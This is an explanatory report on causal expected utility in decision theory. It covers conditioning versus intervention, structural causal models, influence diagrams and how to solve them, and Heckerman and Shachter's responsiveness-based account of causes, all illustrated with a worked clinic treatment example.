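# Causal expected utility in influence diagrams, planning models and decision analysis

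## How does acting differ from observing in an expected-utility calculation?

In decision theory, an act is an option open to a decision maker, such as prescribing a drug. An outcome is something that may follow and that the decision maker cares about, such as recovery. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, taking into account any drawbacks of the act. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of these utilities. To calculate it, the decision maker multiplies each outcome's utility by the outcome's probability if the act is performed, and adds the products. Standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

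The difficulty is how to interpret "probability if the act is performed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying raises it. Conditional probability, $P(o \mid a) = P(o \text{ and } a)/P(a)$, is the share of cases with act $a$ in which outcome $o$ also occurs. Using it gives the student a reason to study, but it fails in other cases because it measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

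Judea Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares two reports of the same barometer reading, one from someone who looked at the instrument and one from someone who forced it to show that value. Only the first report is evidence about the weather, but anyone who simply conditions on the event "the barometer reads x" must draw the same conclusion from both. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, points out that people who chose their acts by conditional probability would avoid the doctor, because people who see a doctor are more likely to be seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

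### Graphs, and what an intervention does to them

Working out what would follow from an act takes a model with causal information in it. The usual starting point is a directed acyclic graph (DAG): a set of nodes, one for each variable, joined by arrows that never lead from a node back to itself. The parents of a node are the nodes with arrows pointing into it, and its descendants are the nodes that one can reach from it by following arrows. A DAG becomes a Bayesian network when the modeller attaches to each variable a probability distribution given its parents. The probability of any full combination of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

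$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $x_i$.

In a clinic example, the variables are severity $S$ (severe or mild), treatment $T$ (drug or no drug) and recovery $R$ (yes or no). The doctors look at severity before they choose a treatment, and both severity and treatment affect recovery, so the arrows are $S \to T$, $S \to R$ and $T \to R$. The joint distribution factorises as $P(s,t,r)=P(s)\,P(t \mid s)\,P(r \mid s,t)$. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the choice of act and the outcome.

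Every pair of variables in the clinic graph has an arrow between them. In larger graphs most pairs do not, and the missing arrows stand for conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one does not change the probability of the other. These independences can be read from the graph with a test called d-separation, which *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines in terms of blocked paths. A set of variables $C$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain $X \to M \to Y$ or a fork $X \leftarrow M \to Y$ with $M$ in $C$, or a collider $X \to M \leftarrow Y$ with neither $M$ nor any descendant of $M$ in $C$. If $C$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $C$. Wet ground is a collider when rain and a sprinkler can both cause it. Even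 if the two causes are unrelated, they become dependent for someone who knows that the ground is wet, because ruling out one makes the other more likely.

So far the arrows have no causal meaning. The graphs $A \to B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \to C$ encode exactly the same conditional independence, and no independence test on passively collected data could tell them apart. What makes a graph causal is a further assumption about what happens when somebody intervenes. A structural causal model spells that assumption out by making each variable a function of its direct causes and a random noise term:

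$$s=f_S(\varepsilon_S),\qquad t=f_T(s,\varepsilon_T),\qquad r=f_R(s,t,\varepsilon_R)$$

The intervention $do(t)$ replaces the middle equation with a constant. Treatment is now set from outside and no longer depends on severity, while the other two equations stay the same. Wang and colleagues call this assumption about the world autonomy, and it can be false. In their example, a treatment changes how patients behave or how the outcome is measured, and so changes $f_R$. The intervention must also be definite enough to perform. Their standard example of an ill-defined treatment is obesity as a cause of heart disease. A person's weight can change through diet, surgery or illness, so "set body-mass index above 30" does not specify a single action.

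In the network, deleting an equation amounts to deleting a factor. The result is the truncated factorisation:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid do(x_j=a))=\prod_{i\neq j}P(x_i \mid pa_i)\quad\text{if } x_j=a,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

For the clinic, the g-formula gives $P(s,r \mid do(t))=P(s)\,P(r \mid s,t)$. This omits the factor $P(t \mid s)$, which describes the doctors' habits. According to Wang and colleagues, Robins introduced the g-formula in 1986, and other authors later rediscovered it as the "manipulation theorem" and the "truncation formula".

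*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) applies the formula to a garden in which the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Turning the sprinkler on supports neither inference, because the calculation represents that action by removing the arrow from season to sprinkler.

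Pearl derives two facts about the formula that matter for later calculations. First, intervening on a variable can change the probabilities of only its descendants. Second, given the values of the variable and its parents, the probabilities of all other variables are the same whether the variable took its value naturally or by intervention. So among severe patients, the chance of recovery with the drug is the same whether a doctor chose the drug in the ordinary way or somebody imposed it.

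An intervention can also be expressed as ordinary conditioning. Pearl adds to the graph an extra parent of the act, with the value "idle" when the act's usual causes determine it and $do(a)$ when someone forces the act to be $a$. Conditioning on this extra node in the enlarged network gives the same answer as the truncated factorisation. Influence diagrams, the graphs that decision analysts draw, similarly give each anticipated decision its own node. Both methods require a causal graph. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) states that the do-operator is undefined for a probability distribution without one.

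### One sum, two sets of probabilities

Causal expected utility is the average utility of an act's outcomes under the interventional distribution:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o \mid do(a))\,u(o,a)$$

The alternative calculation uses the same formula and utilities but replaces $P(o \mid do(a))$ with $P(o \mid a)$. In the clinic example, the two calculations lead to opposite choices.

Suppose half of the patients are severe. Doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Severe patients recover with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not, and mild patients recover with probability 0.8 either way. Recovery is worth 100 and the drug costs 5. Out of 1,000 patients, the records would on average look like this:

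| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 80 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 280 | 500 | 350 |

An analyst who conditions on treatment uses the bottom row, where 280 of 500 treated patients recovered (0.56), compared with 350 of 500 untreated patients (0.70). The expected utilities are $0.56 \times 100 - 5 = 51$ for the drug and $0.70 \times 100 = 70$ for no drug, so on these figures the clinic should stop prescribing it.

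Now take a decision maker who does not know how ill the next patient is and must decide whether to give the drug. Giving it does not change the patient's severity, which is as likely to be severe as mild:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{drug}))=0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.8=0.65$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{no drug}))=0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 0.8=0.55$$

The utilities are $65-5=60$ and 55, so the decision maker should prescribe.

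The drug harms nobody in this example. It raises the recovery rate of severe patients by 0.2 and leaves that of mild patients unchanged. Conditioning and intervening use the same four recovery rates and differ only in how they weight them. Conditioning averages the rates for treated patients over the treated group's mix, which is 80% severe, and the rates for untreated patients over the untreated group's mix, which is 20% severe. The result is a recovery rate 0.14 lower with treatment than without. Intervening uses the same half-and-half mix for both acts, so the recovery rate is 0.10 higher with treatment.

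Cases like this are common in medicine. Baishya and Srinivasan (2025), in *An Introduction to Causal Modelling*, give a small heart-transplant example in which 7 of 13 patients who receive a transplant die, compared with 3 of 7 who do not. But the death rate is two thirds among critically ill patients and one quarter among stable patients, with or without a transplant. The transplant therefore makes no difference to mortality, and the apparent harm arises entirely because critically ill patients get transplants more often.

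The two calculations sometimes agree. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, severity would not have affected treatment, and the bottom row of the table would have shown 0.65 and 0.55, apart from chance variation. The calculations would also agree if severity had no effect on recovery. Pearl's general sufficient condition for agreement is that the outcome is independent of the act's parents, given the act. The report later covers how to recover the interventional numbers from data when that condition fails, by adjusting for confounders or in some other way.

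Philosophers also drew this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper separated two quantities in 1978 that had both been called "expected utility". An act's "value", computed with conditional probabilities, measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Its "utility", computed with the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. In the clinic example, going untreated has the higher value (70 against 51) because it suggests that the patient was only mildly ill, but withholding the drug does not make the illness mild.

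Causal and evidential decision theorists have argued for decades over which quantity to maximise. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, think much of this argument is misplaced. In their view, the disputes are about whether one conditions on an event $E$ or on a different event $I$, an action to bring $E$ about. For example, $E$ could be "this patient received the drug", and $I$ could be "I stepped in and gave this patient the drug, whatever the doctors would have done". Both sides can then keep the rule of conditioning and need only settle which description fits the agent's situation. That seems right for the clinic, where the agent is plainly outside the process that produced the records. It is less clear that this is enough when the agent's own choice comes out of the same process as the data.

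### One distribution for each act

The statistician Philip Dawid argues in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) that a decision maker strictly needs very little of this machinery. For each available act $a$, he introduces a "hypothetical distribution" $P_a$, which expresses the agent's present uncertainty about what would happen if she performed $a$. These distributions, one per act, are the only probabilities the problem requires. The agent ranks them by expected utility, or by any other feature she cares about, and performs the act whose distribution she likes best.

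Dawid gives the example of deciding whether to take two aspirins for a headache. Let $Y$ be the logarithm of the time until the headache goes away, and suppose that $Y$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$ if he takes the aspirins and $\mu_0$ if he does not, with the same variance in both cases. If his loss is $Y$, he should take the aspirins exactly when $\mu_1$ is smaller than $\mu_0$. He does not need to know the probability that he will take them, or how the headache he would have with aspirin relates to the one he would have without. Even if he is unsure of the two means, he needs only a separate opinion about each, because any correlation between those opinions does not affect the calculation. He calls the distributions hypothetical rather than counterfactual because someone deciding what to do next is not supposing anything contrary to known fact.

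In the clinic example, the collection consists of just two numbers, 0.65 and 0.55. Someone who knew these and the utilities could choose correctly without knowing about severity or the doctors' prescribing habits. Dawid also gives an example in which the act changes only the utilities. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, only the chance of getting wet if it rains. He doubts that such a problem is really causal, but it explains why $a$ appears in $u(o,a)$ in the formula above, where it accounts for the cost of the drug.

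Even if one needs only the distributions $P_a$, Pearl argues that graphs are useful because there are too many distributions to write down one at a time. One cannot deduce the distribution under two acts together from $P_A$ and $P_B$, the distributions under each act alone, so a list would need an entry for every combination. With ten yes-or-no variables, each of which can be set to yes, set to no or left alone, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations. A causal network over the same variables, with at most three parents each, needs at most 80 probabilities, and the truncated factorisation generates the distribution for every combination from them.

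Pearl and Dawid have since disagreed in print about what the graph adds. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, grants that Dawid's approach can handle everything that concerns interventions, but objects that it cannot express counterfactuals and that an analyst needs causal knowledge in something like graphical form before writing down Dawid's assumptions. Dawid (2022), in a reply that reuses his earlier title, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answers that the causal content of a graph is just a set of claims that certain conditional distributions stay the same whether or not anyone intervenes, and that predicting the effects of interventions does not require structural equations. The disagreement does not change the expected utility an analyst computes. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) partly confirms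 this. It reformulates Dawid's theory in a way that is essentially equivalent to the original and also matches a graphical form of the rival "potential outcomes" approach, which gives each person a separate outcome variable for each treatment.

The choice of graph, however, can change which probabilities the decision should use. Suppose the clinic had recorded severity a week after the treatment decision instead of before it. The table could contain the same numbers, so it couldn't show when severity was recorded. But the arrow would now run from treatment to severity, meaning that the drug was making people worse. If nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery, treatment would have no parents in the graph. Observing a treatment and choosing it would then give the same probabilities of recovery, and 0.56 and 0.70 would be the right ones to act on.

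A decision maker may be unsure which graph is true. *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (2019) handles this by averaging over the candidate graphs. The agent computes $P_g(o \mid do(a))$ for each graph $g$, weights it by her probability for that graph, and chooses the action that maximises expected utility under the resulting mixture. Suppose she gives probability $p$ to the first clinic, where severity comes before treatment, and $1-p$ to the second. Prescribing the drug then has expected utility $60p+51(1-p)$, and withholding it has $55p+70(1-p)$. She should prescribe only if $p$ exceeds $19/24$, or about 0.79. The threshold is high because wrongly prescribing in the second clinic loses 19 units of utility, compared with 5 for wrongly withholding in the first.

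## How does an influence diagram represent and solve a decision?

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph that represents the decision maker's options, goals and uncertain variables. Decision analysts developed it in the 1970s, when their usual tool was the decision tree. A decision tree has a separate branch for each act and each chance result, in the order the decision maker meets them, so every extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of endpoints. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree.

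Much of the early work took place at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where the US defence research agency DARPA funded a project on computer aids for decision making. The project began in June 1974, with James Matheson as principal investigator and Allen Miller as project scientist, according to SRI's progress report *Software Development for Decision Analysis*. Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice described the method in a 1976 report. Ronald Howard and Matheson then wrote the article that became the standard reference, although for years it existed only as a technical report, dated 1981. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, introduces the article's first publication in a journal and recalls how hard readers had worked to find copies. The article, Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*, presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people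 without technical training can understand.

Before influence diagrams, analysts needed two trees for one problem. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, say that the diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees and "nature's trees". A nature's tree sets out the uncertain events in the order that makes their probabilities easiest to assess. For a medical test, that order usually runs from the illness to the result, because laboratories measure how often ill people test positive. A decision tree needs the opposite order, because the doctor sees the result first and never sees the illness directly, so the analyst had to convert one tree to the other by hand.

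### Nodes and arcs

Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, describes three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as ovals, stand for uncertain variables. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, stand for choices the decision maker controls completely. Utility nodes, which Shachter calls value nodes, hold the numbers the decision maker wants to maximise. If there are several utility nodes, the total utility is normally their sum.

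The meaning of an arc depends on the node it points to. An arc into a chance node is a conditional arc and means the same as in a Bayesian network. An arc into a decision node is an informational arc and means that the decision maker will know the parent's value before she chooses. An arc into a utility node means that the utility is a function of the parent's value.

Now suppose that the clinic from the previous section buys a severity test, which is positive for 90% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The doctor sees the test result but not the severity itself. The diagram has five nodes:

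| Node | Kind | Parents | What the analyst enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Chance | None | Severe 0.5, mild 0.5 |
| Test result | Chance | Severity | Positive: 0.9 if severe, 0.2 if mild |
| Treatment | Decision | Test result | The options: drug or no drug |
| Recovery | Chance | Severity, treatment | Severe: 0.5 with the drug, 0.3 without; mild: 0.8 either way |
| Utility | Utility | Recovery, treatment | 100 for recovery, minus 5 for the drug |

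The treatment node has no probabilities. In place of the doctors' habits, $P(t \mid s)$, the decision maker will supply a policy $\pi(t \mid x)$, a rule that selects a treatment for each test result $x$. The expected utility of a policy is

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{s,x,t,r}P(s)\,P(x \mid s)\,\pi(t \mid x)\,P(r \mid s,t)\,u(r,t)$$

This expected utility is causal as long as $P(r \mid s,t)$ correctly predicts what treatment would do. The next section covers which arcs must be causal for this prediction to be correct.

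An informational arc shows what the doctor knows when she chooses a treatment. Shachter warns against reading these arcs as a list of everything the decision depends on, because every number in the diagram can affect which act is best. The clinic's choice depends on how common severe illness is, even though no arc runs from severity to treatment. The doctor knows only the values of the decision's own parents, so a chain of arcs from severity through the test result to treatment doesn't mean that she knows the severity.

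A missing arc also represents an assumption, and a wrong one can be expensive. Shachter gives the example of a 1956 model of bidding for contracts, which implied that a company that knew its own bid would learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. In fact, a company that outbids everyone else has some reason to think it has overestimated the value, a problem known as the winner's curse. By the time analysts discovered the error in 1971, it had cost oil companies many millions of dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast. Shachter argues that the assumption was hard to see in the mathematics, whereas a graph would have made it obvious.

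Problems with several decisions need a rule about what the decision maker remembers. The usual rule, no-forgetting, is that the decisions happen in a fixed order and that at each one she knows all her earlier choices and everything she knew when she made them. Shachter illustrates this with a patient who may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection. She first decides whether to have a biopsy, which removes some brain tissue, and then whether to take vidarabine, a drug with serious side effects. Without a biopsy, the node for its result takes the value "not available". Under no-forgetting, she remembers the biopsy decision and any result when she decides about the drug, so analysts often leave the corresponding arcs out of the drawing.

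### Solving the diagram one node at a time

Shachter published a procedure in 1986 that solves such a diagram directly. It removes nodes until only utility remains, and each removal leaves the expected utility of the best policy unchanged. The procedure has three main operations:

- **Expectation** removes a chance node whose only child is the utility node. The new utility function is the average of the old one, weighted by the probabilities of the variable's values.
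- **Maximisation** removes a decision node whose only child is the utility node, provided that the decision maker knows all the other variables that the utility still depends on. For each combination of their values, the analyst records the act with the highest utility.
- **Arc reversal** turns an arc between two chance nodes around with Bayes' rule. It prepares a node for removal when the node still has a child other than utility.

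The analyst can remove any chance or decision node without children, because it no longer affects the utility. If there are several utility nodes, the analyst must also add them together, preferably late, so that the earlier calculations involve fewer variables.

In the clinic example, recovery can be removed first because its only child is utility. The average utility of giving the drug to a severe patient is $0.5 \times 100 - 5 = 45$, and the same calculation gives 75 for a mild patient. Without the drug, the average utility is 30 for a severe patient and 80 for a mild one. Utility now depends only on severity and treatment.

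The treatment decision must wait, since utility depends on severity and the doctor doesn't know it. Severity must wait too, because it still has an arc to the test result. Reversing that arc takes two calculations:

$$P(x)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(x \mid s),\qquad P(s \mid x)=\frac{P(s)\,P(x \mid s)}{P(x)}$$

A positive result has probability $0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2=0.55$, and the probability of severe illness after one is $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82. After a negative result it is $0.05/0.45$, or about 0.11. These calculations do the reordering that analysts used to carry out between two trees, and the clinic's diagram can then be converted directly into a decision tree.

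The arc now runs from the test result to severity, whose only child is utility. Removing severity by expectation leaves a utility for each combination of test result and treatment:

| Test result | Probability | Chance that the patient is severe | Utility with drug | Utility without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.55 | 0.82 | 50.45 | 39.09 |
| Negative | 0.45 | 0.11 | 71.67 | 74.44 |

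The doctor knows the test result, so we can remove the decision node next. The better choice is the drug after a positive result and no drug after a negative one. Averaging over the two results gives an expected utility of $0.55\times 50.45+0.45\times 74.44=61.25$.

Without the test, the clinic's best option was to treat everyone, which was worth 60. The gain of 1.25 comes entirely from the patients with negative results, whom the clinic now leaves untreated. Of 1,000 patients, 450 test negative, and not treating them saves 2,250 units in drug costs. But 50 of those 450 are severely ill, and 10 of the 50 would have recovered only with the drug, which is a total loss of 1,000 units. The net gain is 1,250 units, or 1.25 per patient.

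An arc cannot be reversed while a second directed path leads from the parent to the child, because the reversal would create a cycle. The analyst has to deal with the nodes on the other path first. Shachter's procedure always finds a valid order if the diagram has no cycles and satisfies no-forgetting.

### Why large diagrams are hard

The tables in the clinic example are small, but solving an influence diagram can make tables grow. Reversing an arc makes each of its two nodes inherit the other's parents, and removing a chance node adds that node's parents to the utility function's. A table over $k$ yes-or-no variables has $2^k$ entries, so a few extra parents can make the calculation much longer.

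No-forgetting adds to the problem. Suppose the clinic tests and treats a patient ten times, with a yes-or-no result and a yes-or-no treatment each time. By the tenth treatment decision, the doctor knows ten results and nine earlier treatments, which can combine in $2^{19}=524{,}288$ ways. A complete policy needs an act for each combination.

Some of this information may be useless. If the doctor could see severity directly, she would learn nothing more about recovery from the severity test, so her policy would not need to depend on it. Shachter describes an algorithm, Bayes-Ball, that finds such cases from the graph alone, in time proportional to the graph's size for a single query. The algorithm works through the decisions from last to first and keeps only the observations that could matter for the utilities each decision affects. In a Markov decision process, which a later section covers,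 the current state is the only observation the decision maker needs.

When the history matters, an analyst can drop the no-forgetting rule. In a limited-memory influence diagram, which Lauritzen and Nilsson introduced in 2001, the decision maker knows only the variables with arcs into the decision. A doctor who sees only the latest result and the previous treatment needs a table with four rows instead of 524,288 at the tenth decision. Dropping the rule is sometimes also more realistic. *Influence diagrams for team decision analysis* (2005) treats a team whose members share beliefs and goals, but not all their information, as one person with imperfect recall.

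With limited memory, the best policy may be worth less than the best policy with full memory. It is also harder to find, because the best act at one decision can depend on choices elsewhere that the decision maker cannot see. For example, a nurse and a doctor must each pick protocol A or B without knowing what the other picks. The result is worth 10 if both pick A, 6 if both pick B and 0 if they differ. A search that starts with both on B and changes one person's choice at a time will stop there, since either change alone lowers the value from 6 to 0. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report that the default algorithm in Hugin, a commercial program for influence diagrams, also changes one choice at a time and can miss the best policy in some limited-memory diagrams. Exact algorithms also exist.

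### Turning the diagram into an optimisation problem

Terho and colleagues instead reach an exact answer by converting the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can then search for the best policy without needing the no-forgetting rule. An analyst can also add constraints, such as a budget the policy must never exceed.

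An earlier method called Decision Programming gives every complete combination of chance values and acts its own variable. The clinic has 16 such combinations. The new formulation needs a variable only for each combination of acts and values that some decision maker observes, and adds up everything else in advance. For the clinic that leaves four, with these contributions to expected utility:

| | Drug | No drug |
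|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 27.75 | 21.50 |
| Negative result | 32.25 | 33.50 |

The program must choose one entry from each row, and the best choice is $27.75+33.50=61.25$, as before.

The saving is larger when a diagram contains many variables that nobody observes. One test problem, on the inspection and maintenance of a turbine, has nine chance nodes and two decisions with three options each. With six values per chance node, there are $6^9\times 3^2$ combinations, or about 91 million. Only five of the chance nodes inform a decision, which reduces the number to $6^5\times 3^2=69{,}984$.

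Terho and colleagues compared their formulation with Decision Programming and with a formulation based on "rooted junction trees", which gathers the variables into overlapping groups. They generated 50 random versions of each problem and allowed one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. Average times with the solver's default settings were:

| Problem | New formulation | Junction tree | Decision Programming |
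|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 values per chance node | 2.6 s | 42 s | Out of memory |
| Turbine, 4 values | 49 s | 10 of 50 solved | Out of memory |
| Turbine, 6 values | 1,111 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Oil drilling, 6 available tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
| Oil drilling, 7 tests | 107 s | None solved | None solved |
| Oil drilling, 8 tests | Out of memory | None solved | None solved |

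In a lake-management problem, the objective was to maximise the average utility of the worst 20% of outcomes instead of expected utility. With ten values per variable, the new formulation took 1.7 seconds on average, while the other two formulations solved no instances within an hour.

These gains postpone the exponential growth but don't remove it. With eight oil tests, the new formulation needs about 30 million variables. Its advantage also depends on the structure of the problem. The driller above orders all the tests at once. If she could wait for one result before ordering the next test, she would have more information to consider in each testing decision, and the junction-tree formulation would be more efficient. Junction trees also do well on problems that repeat the same structure over time, because their size depends mainly on the largest group of variables they must handle together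 and much less on the total number of variables.

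## Which parts of an influence diagram are causal?

The causal part of an influence diagram is how its probabilities depend on the decisions. An arc between two chance nodes may mean only that one variable is evidence about the other.

A decision node lists options and has no probability distribution, so the diagram contains no joint distribution over acts and outcomes that anyone could condition on. For each act $d$, it contains a separate distribution over the chance variables:

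$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid d)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

In an influence diagram, $P(x \mid d)$ is a product with one factor for each chance node, and $d$ appears as a fixed value wherever the decision is a parent. This is the truncated factorisation, because the diagram has no factor for the decision itself. Provided that the analyst enters the probabilities that would hold if the decision maker performed each act, $P(x \mid d)$ is already the interventional distribution and the diagram needs no do-operator.

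A correct graph doesn't guarantee that the clinic's analyst enters the right numbers. Suppose she leaves out severity and draws only treatment, recovery and utility. The graph is still correct, and the correct recovery rates are 0.65 with the drug and 0.55 without. But she could repeat the mistake from the first section and copy 0.56 and 0.70 from the records.

Arcs between chance nodes need not run from cause to effect. Solving the clinic's diagram involved reversing the arc from severity to test result, and the expected utility stayed the same even though a test result doesn't make anyone ill. One could also reverse the arc from severity to recovery. Severity would then need an arc from treatment, because among patients who recover, 38% of those given the drug are severe, compared with 27% of those not given it. The drug still has no effect on severity, since the probability of a severe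 case is 0.5 under either act. So even an arc out of a decision doesn't prove that the decision affects the variable it points to. For choosing an act, the diagram has to give the right joint distribution under each act, whichever way the arcs between chance nodes point.

### Responsiveness

In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) define cause using only ideas that decision analysts already had. They start from three notions in Leonard Savage's 1954 account of decisions. Acts are what the decision maker can choose. A state of the world is a full description of everything relevant that she cannot choose. A consequence is anything that may happen to her. The act and the state together determine the consequence, so all her uncertainty about consequences is uncertainty about the state.

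In Savage's example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette when the egg is good and loses the other five when it is bad. The state is whether the sixth egg is good, and he could find that out by inspecting it. Usually, nobody can find out the state. For someone deciding whether to quit smoking, there are four states: she gets cancer either way, neither way, only if she continues, or only if she quits. She will never know for certain which state was true, because she can't both continue and quit.

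Let $x[s,d]$ be the value of variable $x$ in state $s$ under act $d$. The variable is responsive to the decision if $x[s,d_1]\neq x[s,d_2]$ for some possible state $s$ and some pair of acts $d_1$ and $d_2$. In the clinic, recovery is responsive to treatment, but severity is not.

A variable that is unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it. The converse is false, as a bet on a fair coin shows. The person tossing the coin doesn't know whether the bet is on heads or tails. However the coin lands, switching the bet would reverse the result, so winning is responsive to the bet. But the probability of winning is one half for either bet. An analyst who leaves the coin out of the diagram therefore needs no arc from the bet to winning, and her expected utilities will still be correct.

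### Causes relative to a decision

To say what lies between a decision and its effects, Heckerman and Shachter use a restricted form of responsiveness. A variable $x$ is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by a set of variables $Y$ if, for every possible state and every pair of acts,

$$Y[s,d_1]=Y[s,d_2]\ \Rightarrow\ x[s,d_1]=x[s,d_2]$$

In other words, the decisions cannot change $x$ without also changing something in $Y$.

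Their example is a physician who either recommends a treatment or advises against it. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and is cured or isn't. There are four possible results under each recommendation, and so 16 states, including these:

| State | If the physician recommends it | If the physician advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complier, helped | Takes it, cured | Doesn't take it, not cured |
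| Complier, hurt | Takes it, not cured | Doesn't take it, cured |
| Defier, helped | Doesn't take it, not cured | Takes it, cured |
| Always taker, cured | Takes it, cured | Takes it, cured |
| Never taker, not cured | Doesn't take it, not cured | Doesn't take it, not cured |
| Judged impossible | Takes it, cured | Takes it, not cured |

The last state is one of four in which the recommendation changes whether the patient is cured without changing what the patient does. The physician gives all four probability zero. In the other 12 states, the recommendation can affect the cure only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment.

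Heckerman and Shachter then define a set of variables $C$ as causes of $x$, with respect to the decisions, if $x$ is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by $C$ and this is not true of any proper subset of $C$. Taking the treatment is a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation. The definition allows more than one set of causes, so the recommendation by itself is also a cause.

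The arcs in an ordinary diagram don't follow this definition. Suppose a gene influences both whether patients follow advice and how they react to the treatment. Among patients who take the treatment, those who did so against advice may be genetically unusual. If the analyst leaves the gene out, she has to draw an arc from recommendation to cure, although the recommendation affects the cure only through the treatment. In the coin bet, by contrast, there is an effect but no arc.

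Under this definition, the gene isn't a cause of anything with respect to the recommendation, because the recommendation cannot change it. One can call it a cause only by naming a decision that would change it, such as gene therapy. The decision need not be feasible, but which decision one names can matter. Someone might believe that a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to changing chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery on a newborn.

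A gas in a cylinder with a movable top is a physical example. Putting weights on the top sets the pressure, and the volume adjusts, while fixing the top at some height sets the volume, and the pressure adjusts. Each variable causes the other with respect to a different decision, and nobody can make both decisions at once. This dependence on decisions is odd in a general theory of causation, but it matters little to a decision maker, since she needs to know only what her own options would change.

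In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman use responsiveness to define two conditions for a causal influence diagram. If no directed path leads from the decisions to a variable, the variable must be unresponsive to the decisions. If every such path passes through $Y$, the variable must be unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by $Y$. Both conditions concern missing paths. The coin-bet diagram without the coin fails the first condition because winning responds to the bet, but no directed path leads from the bet to winning.

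### Mapping variables and canonical form

Heckerman and Shachter hold that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for choosing an act but not for answering counterfactual questions. The clinic's severe patients show why. Half of them recover with the drug and 30% recover without it, and both of these populations would produce those rates:

| Type of severe patient | Population A | Population B |
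|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug | 20% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 30% |
| Recovers either way | 30% | 0% |
| Recovers neither way | 50% | 20% |

The drug has the same expected utility in both populations, but they differ in the probability that a severe patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it. That probability is $0.3/0.5=0.6$ in population A and zero in population B. The diagram contains only the two recovery rates, so it does not determine this probability.

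The missing information is the patient's type. Heckerman and Shachter represent it with a mapping variable $x(Y)$, whose values are all the functions from $Y$ to $x$. In the physician's problem, the mapping variable from recommendation to treatment has the values complier, defier, always taker and never taker. The one from treatment to cure has the values helped, hurt, always cured and never cured. This second variable is well defined only if some decision could force the patient to take the treatment or to go without it, because we never observe what would happen to an always taker without treatment.

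The decision maker has to make more judgements with mapping variables than with an ordinary influence diagram. With two acts and two possible outcomes, there are four types, which need three independent probabilities, whereas an ordinary diagram needs two rates. With $a$ acts and $c$ possible outcomes there can be $c^a$ types, though independence assumptions can reduce the number of probabilities to assess.

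An influence diagram is in canonical form if every chance variable that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of a decision, and every chance variable that descends from a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. For each responsive variable, the analyst identifies its causes and adds the mapping variable from those causes to it. She then assesses how the unresponsive variables, which include the mapping variables, depend on one another. All the uncertainty is in variables that the decisions cannot change. A patient's type, for example, stays the same when one imagines a different treatment, which makes counterfactual calculations possible. In 1990, Howard developed an earlier version, now called Howard canonical form, to calculate the value of information. In his version, mapping variables could map only from decisions, not from chance variables such as the treatment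 a patient takes.

Pearl's structural equations are a special case. Suppose that each chance variable $x$ has its own intervention variable $\hat{x}$, which is either "idle" or sets $x$ to a value, and that $\hat{x}$ and the parents of $x$ are together causes of $x$. Canonical form then gives one equation per variable:

$$x=f_x\big(pa_x,\ \hat{x},\ x(pa_x,\hat{x})\big)$$

The mapping variable takes the place of the random noise term in a structural causal model. The claim that noise comes from outside the model then means concretely that the noise is unresponsive to the decisions. The substitution also shows what an analyst must judge to decide whether two noise terms are independent.

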